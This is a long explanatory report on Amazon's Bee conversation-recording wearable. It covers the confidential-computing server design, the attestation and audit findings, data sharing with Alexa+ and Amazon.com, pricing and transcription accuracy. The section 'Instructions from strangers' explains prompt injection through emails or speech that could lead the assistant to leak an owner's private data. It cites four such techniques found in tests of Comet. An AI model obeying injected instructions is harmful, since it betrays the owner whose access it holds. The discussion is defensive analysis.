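T3 puts the Looki L1, a wearable with a camera, in the same class as Bee because it is also supposed to capture memories and follow up on them automatically, so Amazon wasn't alone in moving from notes to proactive help. A camera could supply details that nobody says aloud, such as the date on a concert poster or the surname on a badge. But it also uses more power than a microphone and captures people who haven't spoken.

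Plaud, which Bloomberg named as a competitor with a similar purpose, sells small recorders that people clip on or attach to a phone. The recorders suit meetings and interviews better than all-day use. They save the audio, which makes them a better choice than Bee for a journalist who needs exact quotations.

Motorola showed Project Maxwell, a pendant with a camera and microphones, so the wearer can ask about whatever is in view. It was a proof of concept and not for sale. The Pioneer had been on the market for about a year by then, and its owners could try Actions without buying anything new.

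## January to September 2026: a server design meant to keep Amazon from reading transcripts

In the January 2026 post that introduced Actions, Zollo repeated a privacy promise from Bee's startup years, that Bee processes conversations in real time and stores no audio. Zollo also made a promise that was new since the sale. According to Amazon, Bee had added a layer of protection that gave only customers access to their transcripts and summaries, so neither Amazon nor Bee could read them "unless customers choose to share their data".

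The second promise matters more because, as critics of the sale had pointed out, a company that deletes the audio but can read the transcript still has nearly everything useful.

### Whether Bee can also record

Bee's servers have to hold audio in memory at least briefly to transcribe it, even if "no audio is ever stored." Amazon (2026) was more precise when it launched the new devices in October, saying that Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it. The January post gives no time limit for the deletion and doesn't cover what happens when the owner's phone loses its signal. Either some device holds the audio until the connection returns, or Bee misses those words.

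A remark in *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026) seems to contradict the promise. Siegler, a technology columnist, had bought one of the new devices. A hotel charged him for a drink he hadn't ordered, and Bee's account of his conversation with the bartender matched his memory. He explained that this was a summary and not a recording, "though it can do that too".

Siegler doesn't say how Bee would record or where he saw the option. He most likely meant that it can transcribe a whole conversation. Amazon also uses "recording" loosely. Its January post says the green LED shows when the device is "recording", and its October post says users get a prompt to ask for permission "each time a recording is started". But the same October sentence says audio is "never stored" and that nobody can access or share it, which an option to save audio would contradict. Siegler's offhand remark isn't enough to show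 that such an option exists.

Owners can check that the app has no audio to play, but, as with the second promise, they depend on somebody inspecting the server software to confirm that the servers deleted the audio.

### Why a server normally has to read the text

Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles a message, the recipient's phone unscrambles it, and the company's servers pass it along without being able to read it. Bee can't copy this arrangement because its servers have to turn speech into text and summarize it. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, but these methods are far too slow for large language models.

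*Private AI*, a conference talk from TikTok (Sun and Guzzo, 2026), explains that the most powerful models run on server hardware, so the company that runs them can typically see whatever its users send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that keeping data only on people's own devices, with no servers involved, gives attackers no central target. Bee's founders had hoped to avoid servers too, but Bee's local models are still in testing.

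The main alternative is confidential computing. The server decrypts the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. Software inside can read the text, but an administrator looking in from outside should see only encrypted data. Meta uses this approach to summarize unread WhatsApp messages. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises, much as Amazon does, that not even Meta can access the messages.

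The engineer Steve Korshakov wants Bee's assistant to work for days at a time without draining the owner's battery or needing the phone to be online (*Privacy-Preserving Intelligence*, 2026). The assistant also has a permanent memory. Both make its task harder than answering single requests. A server that summarizes one WhatsApp thread can delete it a second later, but Bee's servers must be able to open months of notes while the owner is asleep.

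### The people the design has to stop

Amazon calls its system Bee Private Compute. Korshakov doesn't use the name in his talk, but he describes how Bee's servers handle private data. Such designs start from a threat model, which sets out who might try to get at the data and how, and his is mainly about Amazon's own staff. He calls Bee one of the most sensitive capture devices on the market, because within a week of wearing it people usually tell friends and family something extremely private. The aim was to keep everyone at Amazon, including his own team, from being able to look at the data.

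The sale made that harder. As a startup, Bee rented servers from Amazon's cloud business, which assures customers that it can't see their data. That assurance was no longer enough once Bee's own engineers worked for Amazon. Korshakov says Bee had to add protection against threats from inside the company, though he told the audience he wasn't sure how much more he could say.

Bee's team made encryption compulsory, so neither a customer nor an engineer can switch it off. It also tried to keep the system small enough to inspect. By Korshakov's count, Bee wrote about 20,000 lines of its own code, mostly to check what the servers are running, and used common, established software for the rest. He helped build custom encryption at the messaging company Telegram and now considers that approach questionable.

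### How the phone decides whether to release the key

The encryption key originates on the owner's phone, the only place it is stored permanently. The servers can't decrypt anything until the phone temporarily shares the key with them. Before sharing it, the phone requests an attestation, which is signed evidence from a server about which software it is running.

In a typical system, the server starts up and computes a fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one line of the code. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that software can't extract. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. Korshakov left the details of Bee's own method out of his talk as too complicated and said that Bee would publish them at some point.

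The phone also checks that the software appears in a public log. Bee uses Sigstore, an open-source project for signing and recording software releases. Log entries are permanent, which makes it hard to change the software secretly. If somebody at Amazon wrote a version that copied out transcripts, phones would not send it the key unless its fingerprint was in the log, where anyone could see that a new version existed.

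If the checks succeed, the phone sends its key to Bee's main server software, which copies it to selected machines inside the protected system. Each copy expires after seven days. Korshakov says 24 hours would be too short, because an owner might not open the phone for a day and the assistant would miss something. But the seven-day period also means the servers can still open that owner's notes for up to a week after the phone last made contact.

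How far an attestation can be trusted depends on who signs it. Korshakov told a questioner that Bee runs on "normal EC2 instances", the virtual machines that Amazon rents to the public. On some of these, the chipmaker AMD vouches for the processor, while on others Amazon's own Nitro hardware provides the signature. He didn't say which kind Bee uses. If it is Nitro, the owner's phone relies on Amazon's signature to check a system that is supposed to keep Amazon out. That could still stop a curious employee, but it would be weaker protection if the company itself decided to read transcripts. Amazon also keeps the machines in its own data centers, and trusted hardware is generally less secure against someone who can open a server and attach equipment to it.

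### New software and the teams that approve it

Bee has to update its servers, and someone could use any update to add code that reads transcripts. Korshakov accepts that the software has bugs, but he wanted to make it impossible for anyone inside Amazon to release a change unnoticed.

A separate Amazon team, or possibly more than one, controls the log. Bee's engineers can't sign entries. They have built the other team's signing keys into Bee's apps and servers, which reject anything without a matching signature. Senior employees also have to approve changes. Korshakov says it is "virtually impossible" for his team to get around these controls at a company of Amazon's size.

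Approval is slow, so Bee splits each release into two parts. The first is a base image, a standard starting point for every server, which includes the tools for taking fingerprints. The second is a manifest, which lists what a particular server will run on top of the base image. Bee publishes the manifest in the log.

Each server checks itself when it starts and then receives a certificate, a digital document that identifies it to connecting devices. Unlike ordinary website certificates, Bee's also contain the attestation and proof of the log entry, so a phone gets this evidence as it connects. Bee issues the certificates through its own private authority because public authorities would list every one in a public register. Ordinary browsers don't recognize private authorities. Korshakov said Bee would probably add a gateway for normal connections with a lighter check, but it hadn't built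 one by the time of his talk.

The division between teams makes it much harder for one dishonest engineer to steal transcripts. But all these teams, and the team that writes the phone app, report to Amazon's management. The app holds the key, displays the transcripts and checks whether an attestation is good enough. A malicious app update could leak everything without touching the servers, and Korshakov doesn't describe any public log for the app. The owner has to trust Bee and, to a lesser extent, the app store that reviews its updates.

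### Tom's knee operation, from the street to the app

In the earlier example, Tom told Ruth outside a library that he would miss two choir rehearsals because of a knee operation. If Bee's system works as Korshakov describes, Tom's words pass through these stages.

| Stage | Form of Tom's words | Who could read or hear them |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's Pioneer and phone | Sound | Ruth's app; Bee doesn't describe the link between the two devices |
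| The internet | Encrypted data | Nobody along the way |
| Speech recognition on Bee's servers | Sound, then text | Only the software inside the protected system |
| The language model that writes the summary | Text | Only that software; the machine gets the text but not Ruth's key |
| Bee's main server software | Text, and a copy of Ruth's key for up to seven days | Only the software inside the protected system |
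| Long-term storage | Encrypted data | Nobody without the key |
| Ruth's app | Transcript and summary | Ruth, and anyone who can unlock her phone |
| A draft in Ruth's Gmail account | Ordinary text | Ruth and Google, then whoever receives the email |

Encryption hides what people said better than when they said it, so an Amazon engineer who looked at the storage would probably still see that Ruth's account had saved something shortly after five, and roughly how much.

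The machines that run the language models don't hold the key. Someone who exploited a flaw to break into one might read the conversations passing through it, but couldn't use it to unlock Ruth's older notes.

The middle rows of the table depend on Bee running the models itself, as Korshakov says it now does. In early 2025 it was still sharing data with outside firms whose models it used. The privacy notice that AI Engineer lists alongside Korshakov's talk dates from September 2, 2025, and BGR found that it allowed Bee to share data with outside AI services. The notice may have been out of date. In October 2026, though, Bee advertised "top AI models" to its paying subscribers without naming them. Those models would fit Korshakov's account only if they ran on Bee's servers, as openly available models could.

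### What an outsider can check

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a complete outside check of a private AI service. An auditor first reads the source code, builds the program from it and compares the result with the published fingerprint. The server's attestation shows which program is running now, and the public logs show what ran on earlier dates.

Korshakov says that anyone can look up Bee's software in the log, but he doesn't mention publishing the source code. Without the code, an outsider could count the releases and prove that a particular server was running one of them, but couldn't tell whether that release copies transcripts to an Amazon database.

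Bee leaves that job to auditors. Korshakov says it works "all the time" with high-profile audit companies, which he doesn't name. He says Bee can give them any version it has deployed so that they can trace a past mistake. Bee doesn't release the audit material. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024), an academic proposal for making such systems easier to trust, describes three levels of review, each building on the one before: by the maker, by outside specialists and by the wider community. Bee has reached the second level, by Korshakov's account.

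Amazon reportedly says that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited Bee Private Compute, but no report on Bee appears to be public. Trail of Bits publishes only the reports that its clients clear for release, so the lack of one isn't suspicious in itself. However, an audit can cover a whole system over three months or one component in a week, and it can end with a long list of unsolved problems. Until Amazon releases the report or a summary, its customers can't tell which parts the firm examined or whether Bee fixed what it found.

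### Twenty-eight problems in WhatsApp's system

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), Trail of Bits' report for Meta, shows how much a published review can reveal. Six consultants reviewed WhatsApp's private AI system before its launch. The firm delivered its first full draft in March 2025 and the final version that August, after checking Meta's fixes in two further rounds. The report was not made public until 2026.

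The review took twelve weeks of work and found 28 issues. Trail of Bits rated eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. Some would have broken the promise that Meta couldn't read people's messages, and Meta fixed those before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

One high-severity finding was that nothing guaranteed that the attestation was recent, so a genuine signed statement could be out of date. An attacker who broke into a server on Monday and stole its attestation and the matching secret key could present that attestation from a different machine on Friday, unless phones required a new one. The usual defense is for the phone to send a random number that the hardware must include in its signed answer, so an old answer won't work.

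The firm also warned more broadly about inputs that nobody measures. A fingerprint covers only what the server includes in the calculation. If the server also loads a settings file that isn't part of the fingerprint, someone who can edit the file may be able to change what the program does. The phone will still see the approved fingerprint, even though the hardware is working correctly. Trail of Bits concluded that trusted hardware isn't "a silver bullet", because any missing check can let an attacker in.

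Other findings were unrelated to reading messages on the server. Changes of encryption keys could have helped identify users whom WhatsApp meant to keep anonymous, and the app could have left sensitive data in a log on the user's own phone. The anonymity problem matters less for Bee, because its customers have accounts and Korshakov doesn't claim that the servers hide whose notes they are processing.

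Bee does not necessarily have the same flaws. Its engineers wrote their own attestation code and could have learned from Meta's mistakes. But Bee's team had eight people when it joined Amazon, and even Meta, a large company with experienced security engineers, needed outsiders to find eight serious problems in a system built to keep its own staff out.

Security researchers have also studied how attestation can fail when a device connects to a server. The phone has to know that the machine it checked is the same one it is talking to. If nothing ties the two together, an attacker's computer can request an attestation from a genuine server and pass it off as its own, which is called a relay attack. Bee puts the attestation inside the certificate, which is a sensible defense because the certificate also contains the public half of the key that secures the connection. But anyone who steals the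 private half can impersonate the server until the certificate expires. Korshakov doesn't say how long Bee's certificates last.

Protected hardware doesn't guarantee a safe service, as an episode in November 2026 illustrated. The researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in text sent to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them, which exposed a breach or misuse. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, then cut off three providers. According to Miller, one of them was apparently Phala, which runs only services based on trusted hardware. Three providers is a small sample, and the episode doesn't establish that the hardware failed, because the leak could have come from the software around it.

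### What leaves the protected servers

The January promise excludes data that customers choose to share, and much of Bee's usefulness depends on sharing. When Bee saves a draft in Gmail, the text is in an account that Google runs. Google could already read Ruth's email, but it wouldn't have known about Tom's knee unless somebody wrote it down. Bee might now do that by adding a line about who will be missing on Thursday.

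In October, Amazon let customers link Bee to Alexa+ and Amazon.com. If Ruth asks Alexa for a summary of her meeting, Alexa needs the words in readable form to speak them. Amazon.com needs at least the names of products to make shopping suggestions. Both links send information to parts of the company that the encryption was built to keep out. Ruth has to turn the links on, so they don't break the promise, but a customer who has read that "not even Amazon" can see her transcripts may not expect this sharing.

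Bee's command-line tool lets owners export much more at once, copying conversations, facts and to-dos into ordinary files. They can also let an outside assistant such as Claude or Codex search their notes. Korshakov presents this as a selling point, telling his audience they could connect the data to their own systems "and do whatever you want".

The feature is good for anyone who worries that Amazon might shut Bee down, because owners can keep their notes. But Bee's encryption doesn't protect the copies. If Ruth saves a year of conversations to her laptop, their safety depends on the laptop's password and where its backups are stored. Deleting a conversation in the app won't delete it from her files. If she connects an outside assistant, the company that makes it receives any passages the assistant looks up and handles them under its own rules. The tool can also pass on snippets during a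 conversation, so a program that Ruth has set up could send Tom's words to another company while they are still talking.

Tom has no say in any of this. The key is on Ruth's phone, and the encryption protects her from Amazon but gives him no control over her copy. *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026) reports that privacy advocates made a similar point about bystanders when the October devices came out.

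### Instructions from strangers

Encryption also can't stop the assistant from misusing access it is supposed to have. A language model receives both its owner's requests and other people's words as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection. If the assistant follows them, it might look up private information and send it to the attacker, using permissions the owner granted. The server would still pass every attestation check, because it would be running the correct software.

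Trail of Bits tested a similar product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet, and found four such techniques that could have made its assistant leak private data from a user's Gmail account. Bee may handle email differently, and nobody has published a comparable test of it.

Anyone within range of Bee's microphones can also add a sentence to the transcript, as can a television or a video playing on someone's phone. Reviewers found in 2025 that Bee mixed up television and real conversation. Those errors were innocent, but a deliberately misleading sentence would enter the transcript the same way. An attack by voice would be harder than one by email, because the attacker would have to reach the right room and people nearby might notice. A popular broadcast could reach many rooms at once, though most of the Bees in range would belong to people the attacker had no reason to target.

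An audience member asked Korshakov how to prevent an AI agent from doing damage such as wiping a hard drive. Korshakov said Bee had run several experiments to control agents and only sandboxing had worked, which means running the agent in a closed environment where it can reach only the files and services it has been given. He compared this with the brain, which can't stop the heart at will. He also wants something to stand between an agent and whatever it tries to change. He didn't say what that would be for Bee, but Ruth's tap to approve an email could serve that purpose.

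A sandbox would keep a misled assistant away from Ruth's hard drive, but it would protect her mailbox less, because Actions needs access to the mailbox to work. Bee could narrow that access, for instance by letting the assistant write only to people Ruth has emailed before, but then it couldn't contact someone she met that morning. Korshakov had seen the same problem as a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks for its owner. He said it became much less useful once its developers began to tighten its restrictions.

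## October 2026: two new devices, a subscription and shopping suggestions

On October 15, 2026, Amazon announced the Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse, the first new Bee devices since it bought the company. It also introduced a subscription, Bee Pro, and let customers link Bee to Alexa+ and to Amazon's store. The Frontier went on sale in the United States that day.

### A new band and a card for the phone

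The Frontier is much like the Pioneer. People wear it on a silicone wristband or attach it to clothing. It has two microphones, one button, an indicator light and a battery that lasts up to a week. Rao notes that it has no display or health tracking.

The Frontier costs $25 more than the Pioneer, and the published specifications don't fully explain why. The Frontier has an IP67 rating, which means it keeps out dust and should survive half an hour under a meter of water. The new band may also be more comfortable. Bee's startup price may have been too low to sustain.

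The Eclipse is about the size of a credit card and sticks to the back of a phone. It fits phones with MagSafe, Apple's magnetic attachment system, or Qi2, a wireless charging standard with similar magnets (Romero, 2026, *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say*). The card has room for a bigger battery, which Amazon expects to last about three weeks.

| | Bee Pioneer | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
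|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $49.99 | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Where it goes | Wrist or clothing | Wrist or clothing | Back of a phone |
| Microphones | Two | Two | Number unclear |
| Battery life, as advertised | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days | About 21 days |
| Phone calls | Only what is audible in the room | Only what is audible in the room | Both sides |
| Colors | Yellow and black bands | Onyx, Lavender, Sage | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush |
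| Availability | On sale since 2025 | On sale since October 15, 2026 | "Coming soon" in October 2026 |

The Eclipse is usually less exposed than a wristband. It spends much of the day with the phone in a pocket or bag, where cloth muffles voices, and when the owner lays the phone face up on a table, the Eclipse is underneath.

The position helps with phone calls, though. A wristband picks up little of what the caller says when the wearer holds the phone to their ear, but Amazon says the Eclipse can process both sides of a call. It probably gets the caller's voice from the phone's sound or vibrations, as Plaud's phone-mounted recorder does, because phone makers restrict apps from recording calls directly.

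Bee advertises on its home page that its AI "processes both sides of every call". EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* gives a narrower description, in which the owner has to activate the Eclipse and the device then prompts them to get the other participants' permission.

It is unclear whether anyone could buy an Eclipse by December. On launch day, Amazon's store offered only an email alert for when the device goes on sale, according to Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes reported that Amazon still hadn't announced a sale date.

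### Notes for free, help for $11.99 a month

Everyone who buys a Bee gets conversation summaries, recaps and 14 days of memory at no extra cost. Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month or $99.99 a year. It removes the 14-day limit and adds the chat assistant, conversation templates, daily "memories" and a desktop app, which Rao was surprised to find required a subscription. EconoTimes also lists suggested tasks and the connections to Gmail, Google Calendar, Microsoft Outlook, Alexa+ and Amazon.com as paid features.

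New customers now have to pay $11.99 a month for the email and calendar link that Amazon showed in January. Without it, Actions can't save a draft in Gmail or put a meeting on a calendar. Customers on the free plan can't have Bee's chat assistant write an email for them to paste into Gmail either, because the assistant also requires Bee Pro.

Amazon's subscription begins almost exactly where note-taking ends and proactive help starts. Suppose Tom, who books the hall for Ruth's choir, buys a Frontier in November and doesn't subscribe. After he and Ruth discuss moving a rehearsal, his app shows a summary of what they agreed, but it doesn't suggest that he call the library about the room or draft a message to the caretaker. He also loses the summary after two weeks.

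Tom would also have trouble checking that summary, because the free plan doesn't include transcripts. A subscriber could read the transcript and might find that the speech recognition software got a time right but the language model changed it.

The short memory also limits what Tom can learn about himself from the app, since 14 days of notes can't show a six-week trend. The limit could benefit the people he talks to, because Bee would keep less about them, but only if it deletes the old notes rather than hiding them until he pays. It's unclear which it does.

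Bee says that subscription revenue helps pay for the AI services behind the paid features. That is plausible, because Bee has to run several models on everything a wearer captures for as long as they use the device, and a single payment of $50 doesn't cover that indefinitely. But transcription and summarization are probably a large part of the cost, and the free plan still includes summaries. Amazon evidently expects people to pay more readily for help than for notes.

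Low (2026), in *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices*, calls the new devices "cheap and colorful" but warns that buyers will need Bee Pro to make the most of them. Two of the customer reviews on Bee's home page, both dated before the subscription began, praise its low price.

### What happens to Pioneer owners

People who bought a Pioneer before October 15 keep their existing features for free. Ruth is one of them, so her Gmail link and transcripts should continue as before.

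That promise may not cover anything Bee added later. Ruth would probably have to subscribe to connect Alexa+ or Amazon.com. She probably wouldn't need a new device, even though Dotson describes both connections as arriving with the new generation of hardware. Both connections use notes that are already on Bee's servers, and Bee's home page says they require a subscription but doesn't mention a particular model.

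It's less clear what happens if Ruth's Pioneer breaks and she replaces it with a Frontier, which costs $74.99. She keeps her exemption from the subscription if Bee attached it to her account, but if it applies to the device, she would also have to pay $11.99 a month for the service she had before.

### The cost of the first year

New customers get a free month of Bee Pro, so someone who buys a Frontier and pays monthly makes 11 payments in the first year, or $131.89. With the device, the first-year total is $206.88 before tax.

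| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, free plan | $74.99 | Nothing |
| Frontier, Bee Pro paid monthly | $206.88 | $143.88 |
| Frontier, Bee Pro paid yearly | $174.98 | $99.99 |
| Eclipse, Bee Pro paid monthly | $231.88 | $143.88 |
| Eclipse, Bee Pro paid yearly | $199.98 | $99.99 |

The yearly plan is cheaper for anyone who stays subscribed for nine months or more. A customer who wants Bee to draft emails still pays at least three times as much in the first year as someone who bought a Pioneer in January, and has to keep paying after that.

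Plaud charges more for its hardware and limits monthly transcription. It launched the NotePin S, a small wearable recorder, in January 2026 for $179, with 300 free minutes of transcription a month. A plan with 1,200 minutes a month cost about $100 a year, bringing the first-year total to roughly $279. Plaud may have changed its prices since then.

Whether Plaud or Bee is cheaper depends on how much a person records. Someone who records one hour-long meeting a week would stay within Plaud's free allowance and pay only for the device, which costs less than a Frontier with a monthly Bee Pro subscription. Korshakov's figure for a typical Bee wearer works out to more than two hours of speech a day. At that rate, Plaud's 300-minute allowance would run out within three days and its 1,200-minute allowance in about ten.

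### Asking Alexa about yesterday

The link to Alexa+ lets people hear their Bee notes through an Echo speaker, without taking out a phone. According to Dotson, they can ask for things such as meeting summaries, to-dos, memories and older insights.

An owner needs Bee Pro and has to connect Bee to Alexa+. They can then ask an Echo, "What are my Bee to-dos?", which is one of Bee's own examples. The Echo sends the question to Amazon's servers, and Alexa+ has to get the answer from Bee. Software on Bee's side presumably decrypts the relevant notes and sends the text to Alexa+. Alexa+ turns the text into speech, and the Echo plays it.

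Once Alexa+ has the text, Ruth depends on Alexa's privacy rules. It's unclear whether Alexa+ keeps the text of a Bee answer after reading it aloud, or whether it adds the answer to the Alexa history that Ruth can review and delete.

An Echo is also a shared device, so anyone in the kitchen can hear a summary that Ruth would otherwise read alone on her phone. If she asks about Tuesday's conversation with Tom, her family may learn about his knee operation. Someone else in the house might also ask for her to-dos. Alexa+ could partly prevent that by checking who is speaking before it answers, but it is unclear whether it does so for Bee.

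The published examples only involve looking things up. None shows Alexa+ acting unprompted on something Bee has heard, such as by booking a table because the wearer told a friend they should have dinner on Friday. Letting Alexa+ do that would be a much bigger step, because a mistake in the transcript could then cost the wearer money.

### From a remark to the Amazon home page

The link to Amazon.com makes shopping suggestions based on products that people mention in everyday conversation. Bishop reports in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations* (2026) that the link works only for Bee Pro subscribers who opt in.

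Suppose Ruth subscribes and opts in. While her Bee is on, she tells Anna, the choir's pianist, that her music stand has collapsed again. Bee's servers transcribe the conversation, and a language model identifies a music stand as something Ruth might want. She may then see music stands suggested on her Amazon home page as well as in the Bee apps, so some information has to reach Amazon's store.

The words "music stand" and Ruth's customer number would be enough for this, but it is unclear whether Bee sends only those. It might also send details that improve the match, such as her budget or the fact that she runs a choir.

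Bee describes the feature more broadly than Bishop does. On its home page, it promises to use "insights from your life" to suggest items the owner "might need", which could include things nobody named. After Tom mentions his operation, the software could reasonably suggest a get-well card to Ruth. It could also mistake her for the patient and show knee supports on her home page. If she shares the account with her husband, he might then think she has a knee problem.

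Television is another likely source of error. In 2025, Bee mistook broadcasts for real conversation. Commercials are mostly people talking about products, so if the software still makes that mistake, advertisers could influence Ruth's shopping suggestions through the commercials that play on her television.

A poor shopping suggestion does much less harm than an email to the wrong person. Ruth can ignore the knee supports, and nothing in the launch reports suggests that Bee can place an order without her.

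Shopping suggestions are off until the owner links Amazon.com, so disconnecting it in the Bee app should stop new ones. Canceling Bee Pro should also stop them, since the link is a paid feature. But neither step necessarily erases what Amazon.com has already received. If it recorded Ruth's interest in music stands in March, it might keep using that information after she disconnects Bee in April. Anyone who wants to be sure would have to check both the Bee app and their Amazon account.

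### "Unless you choose to share it"

The shopping suggestions drew the sharpest criticism. In TechRadar's *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations*, Eric Hal Schwartz accepts that an assistant could save people a lot of time by remembering appointments or preparing follow-up emails. But he finds it "deeply unsettling" that every casual conversation becomes "a potential shopping cart".

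The feature gives Amazon's store something learned from transcripts, which fits poorly with Amazon's promise that it can't read them. It also comes close to what a skeptical commenter warned of when Amazon bought Bee, except that Amazon asks first and uses people's interests to sell its own goods rather than selling the information to others.

Amazon's standing answer, given on Bee's home page, is that "not even Amazon can access your data unless you choose to share it." If the store receives only product names, Amazon's staff still can't read the conversation where Ruth mentioned the music stand.

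That answer is fair for the owner, provided the opt-in screen makes clear what leaves the protected servers. It works less well for Anna. If she was the one who mentioned the music stand, her remark could reach Amazon's store because of Ruth's choice.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to encourage this sharing. Amazon can learn from a search that Ruth is looking for a music stand, but her complaint to a friend may come days earlier, before she has thought about buying one. That early information could be worth more to Amazon than the profit on a $75 wristband. This incentive doesn't show that Amazon will pressure anyone to opt in, but customers should notice if the app keeps prompting them to.

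The new links also raise a security question. EconoTimes gives results from the Trail of Bits audit of Bee Private Compute, so at least part of the firm's report is known outside Amazon. The auditors found 21 issues. By September 9, after reviewing Amazon's fixes, they counted 17 as resolved, two as partially resolved and two as unresolved. EconoTimes doesn't say how serious the two unresolved issues were.

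Trail of Bits also recommended separate audits of the integrations and of the sandbox that confines Bee's AI agent, once Amazon had enabled them for regular users. This suggests that the firm hadn't fully tested either one. Five weeks later, Amazon was selling integrations as a main reason to subscribe. It may have commissioned those audits by then, but the September result doesn't replace them.

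### Meta, OpenAI and Apple

Meta is also interested in such devices. It already sells camera glasses with an AI assistant, and in December 2025 it bought Limitless, which made a pendant that recorded and summarized conversations, much as Bee does. Limitless stopped selling the pendant to new customers after the deal.

OpenAI bought io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a court that it wouldn't ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

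The Information reported in January 2026 that Apple was working on a pin with cameras and microphones and might release it as early as 2027. An Apple pin could be a particular problem for Bee, which relies on the iPhone for its screen and its connection to the servers, because Apple controls how closely any accessory can work with the iPhone.

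## How well it works: tests of 2026 and research on proactive assistants

In January 2026, TechCrunch's *Why Amazon bought Bee, an AI wearable* pointed out that Bee's accuracy is hard to judge because Bee deletes the audio after transcribing it. A user who doubts a line can't play it back. The article relied largely on an interview with Zollo, not on a long trial. *Hands-on with Bee, Amazon's latest AI wearable* describes the app's segmented notes but doesn't measure how accurate they are.

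Two later accounts are more enthusiastic. In *Skeptic's hands-on review*, Corey Quinn, a self-described skeptic, calls Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good". Quinn is a consultant and writer known for mocking Amazon's cloud business, so he had no obvious wish to flatter the company. But low expectations also make it easier to be impressed, and a buyer can't learn from the remark what Bee got right.

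The columnist M.G. Siegler bought a Bee "almost on a whim" for $75, the price of the Frontier. He published his column ten days after the Frontier went on sale, so he had used it for ten days at most.

He trained the app only on his own voice, yet it soon identified his family members by name. Bee's documentation mentions only generic labels for other people, so the software may have picked up the names from hearing the family use them. This is a much better result than Victoria Song of The Verge had in 2025, when Bee confused her with her friend and their waiter. But a family is an easy case because the device hears the same few voices every day. The improvement could come from better software, the new hardware or the quieter setting, and two people's experiences aren't enough to tell which.

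Siegler's main example is the disputed hotel bar bill, where Bee's summary supported his memory, but the summary would be weak evidence for anyone else. Owners can edit their summaries, and Siegler himself thinks Bee's account could probably be manipulated and might not be allowed in court. A summary also leaves out most of what people say, so he may have ordered the drink even if it isn't mentioned. The transcript would be better evidence, though not as good as the audio.

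He called the notes "maybe not 100% accurate", but close enough to jog his memory. That is a reasonable standard for notes only he will read. He can fill in the gaps because he was there, but the recipient of an email usually wasn't.

These are individual users' impressions, and none includes an error count. Siegler praises the suggested action items but doesn't describe letting Bee draft an email or schedule a meeting. Eleven months after Amazon showed Actions at CES, nobody appears to have published a test of it. It also appears that nobody has worn a Frontier for a month and compared its notes with a diary, as Song did with the Pioneer.

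### Checking a transcript without the sound

Amazon now advertises summary templates, including one for care plans. Suppose Ruth, the choir leader, takes her Bee to her father's medical appointment, with the doctor's agreement. The doctor prescribes fifteen milligrams of a drug, and the speech recognition software writes "fifty". The sentence still reads normally, so nothing on the screen suggests a mistake.

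Ruth can still catch this mistake, because the pharmacy prints the dose on the box. Much of what people say in conversation isn't written down anywhere else. If a friend recommended a plumber over lunch and Bee got the name wrong, Ruth would have to remember the right name or ask again. She is most likely to look something up when she has forgotten it, and that is also when she is least able to notice an error in the transcript.

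Speech recognition can also invent text, which is harder to spot than a misheard number. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared recorded interviews with transcripts made by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In roughly 1% of the clips, Whisper had added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and it did so more often for speakers who paused a lot. About 38% of these additions were harmful in some way, such as describing violence or making up facts about a person.

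Bee doesn't disclose which speech recognition model it uses, and the researchers tested Whisper in 2023, so their rate may not apply to Bee. But a device worn all day picks up a lot of pauses. If the rate were the same for one-minute clips, two hours of speech a day would produce about one invented passage. The researchers needed the recordings to find these passages, because an invented sentence can be as fluent as a real one.

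Hospitals have already faced this problem. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation of Whisper that the medical company Nabla used a version of it to write up doctors' appointments and erased the original audio, citing data safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." As a safeguard, Nabla had doctors edit and approve each note, which works best soon after the appointment. Bee users could likewise check their summaries each evening, but few would keep that up for every conversation.

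Bee has other ways to reduce the problem without keeping audio. Speech recognition software normally calculates how likely each word is to be right, so the app could underline the doubtful ones. Ruth could then check "fifty" while she still remembered the appointment. This wouldn't catch every error, because the software can give a wrong word a high probability. Bee could also run two different models on the audio before deleting it and mark where their transcripts differ.

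The more complete solution would be to keep the audio for a day, encrypted so that only the owner could play it. Bee's server design could probably support that, but Bee would have to give up its promise to delete audio, which Amazon presents as part of the product from the beginning. Anyone who got into Ruth's account during that day could hear her father's appointment as well as read about it. Deleting the audio is a reasonable choice for privacy, but it means Bee's users have to take more of the transcript on trust.

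It also makes Bee harder for outsiders to test. Measuring an error rate takes much more work than wearing the wristband for ten days, because a reviewer has to carry a second recorder, get permission from everyone present, have a person transcribe the recording, and compare the two versions line by line.

### How much software mishears in a room full of people

Amazon says the Frontier's two microphones and noise filtering let it note what matters and ignore what doesn't, even in a crowded restaurant or an open office, but the company gives no figures. The claim combines two tasks: isolating the right voices and identifying what matters in what they say. Filtering can remove the clatter of plates, but the voices at the next table sound much like those at Ruth's. To separate them, software can compare when a sound reaches each microphone and estimate its direction, but that direction keeps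 changing as the wrist moves. The language model then has to identify what matters from whatever words were picked up.

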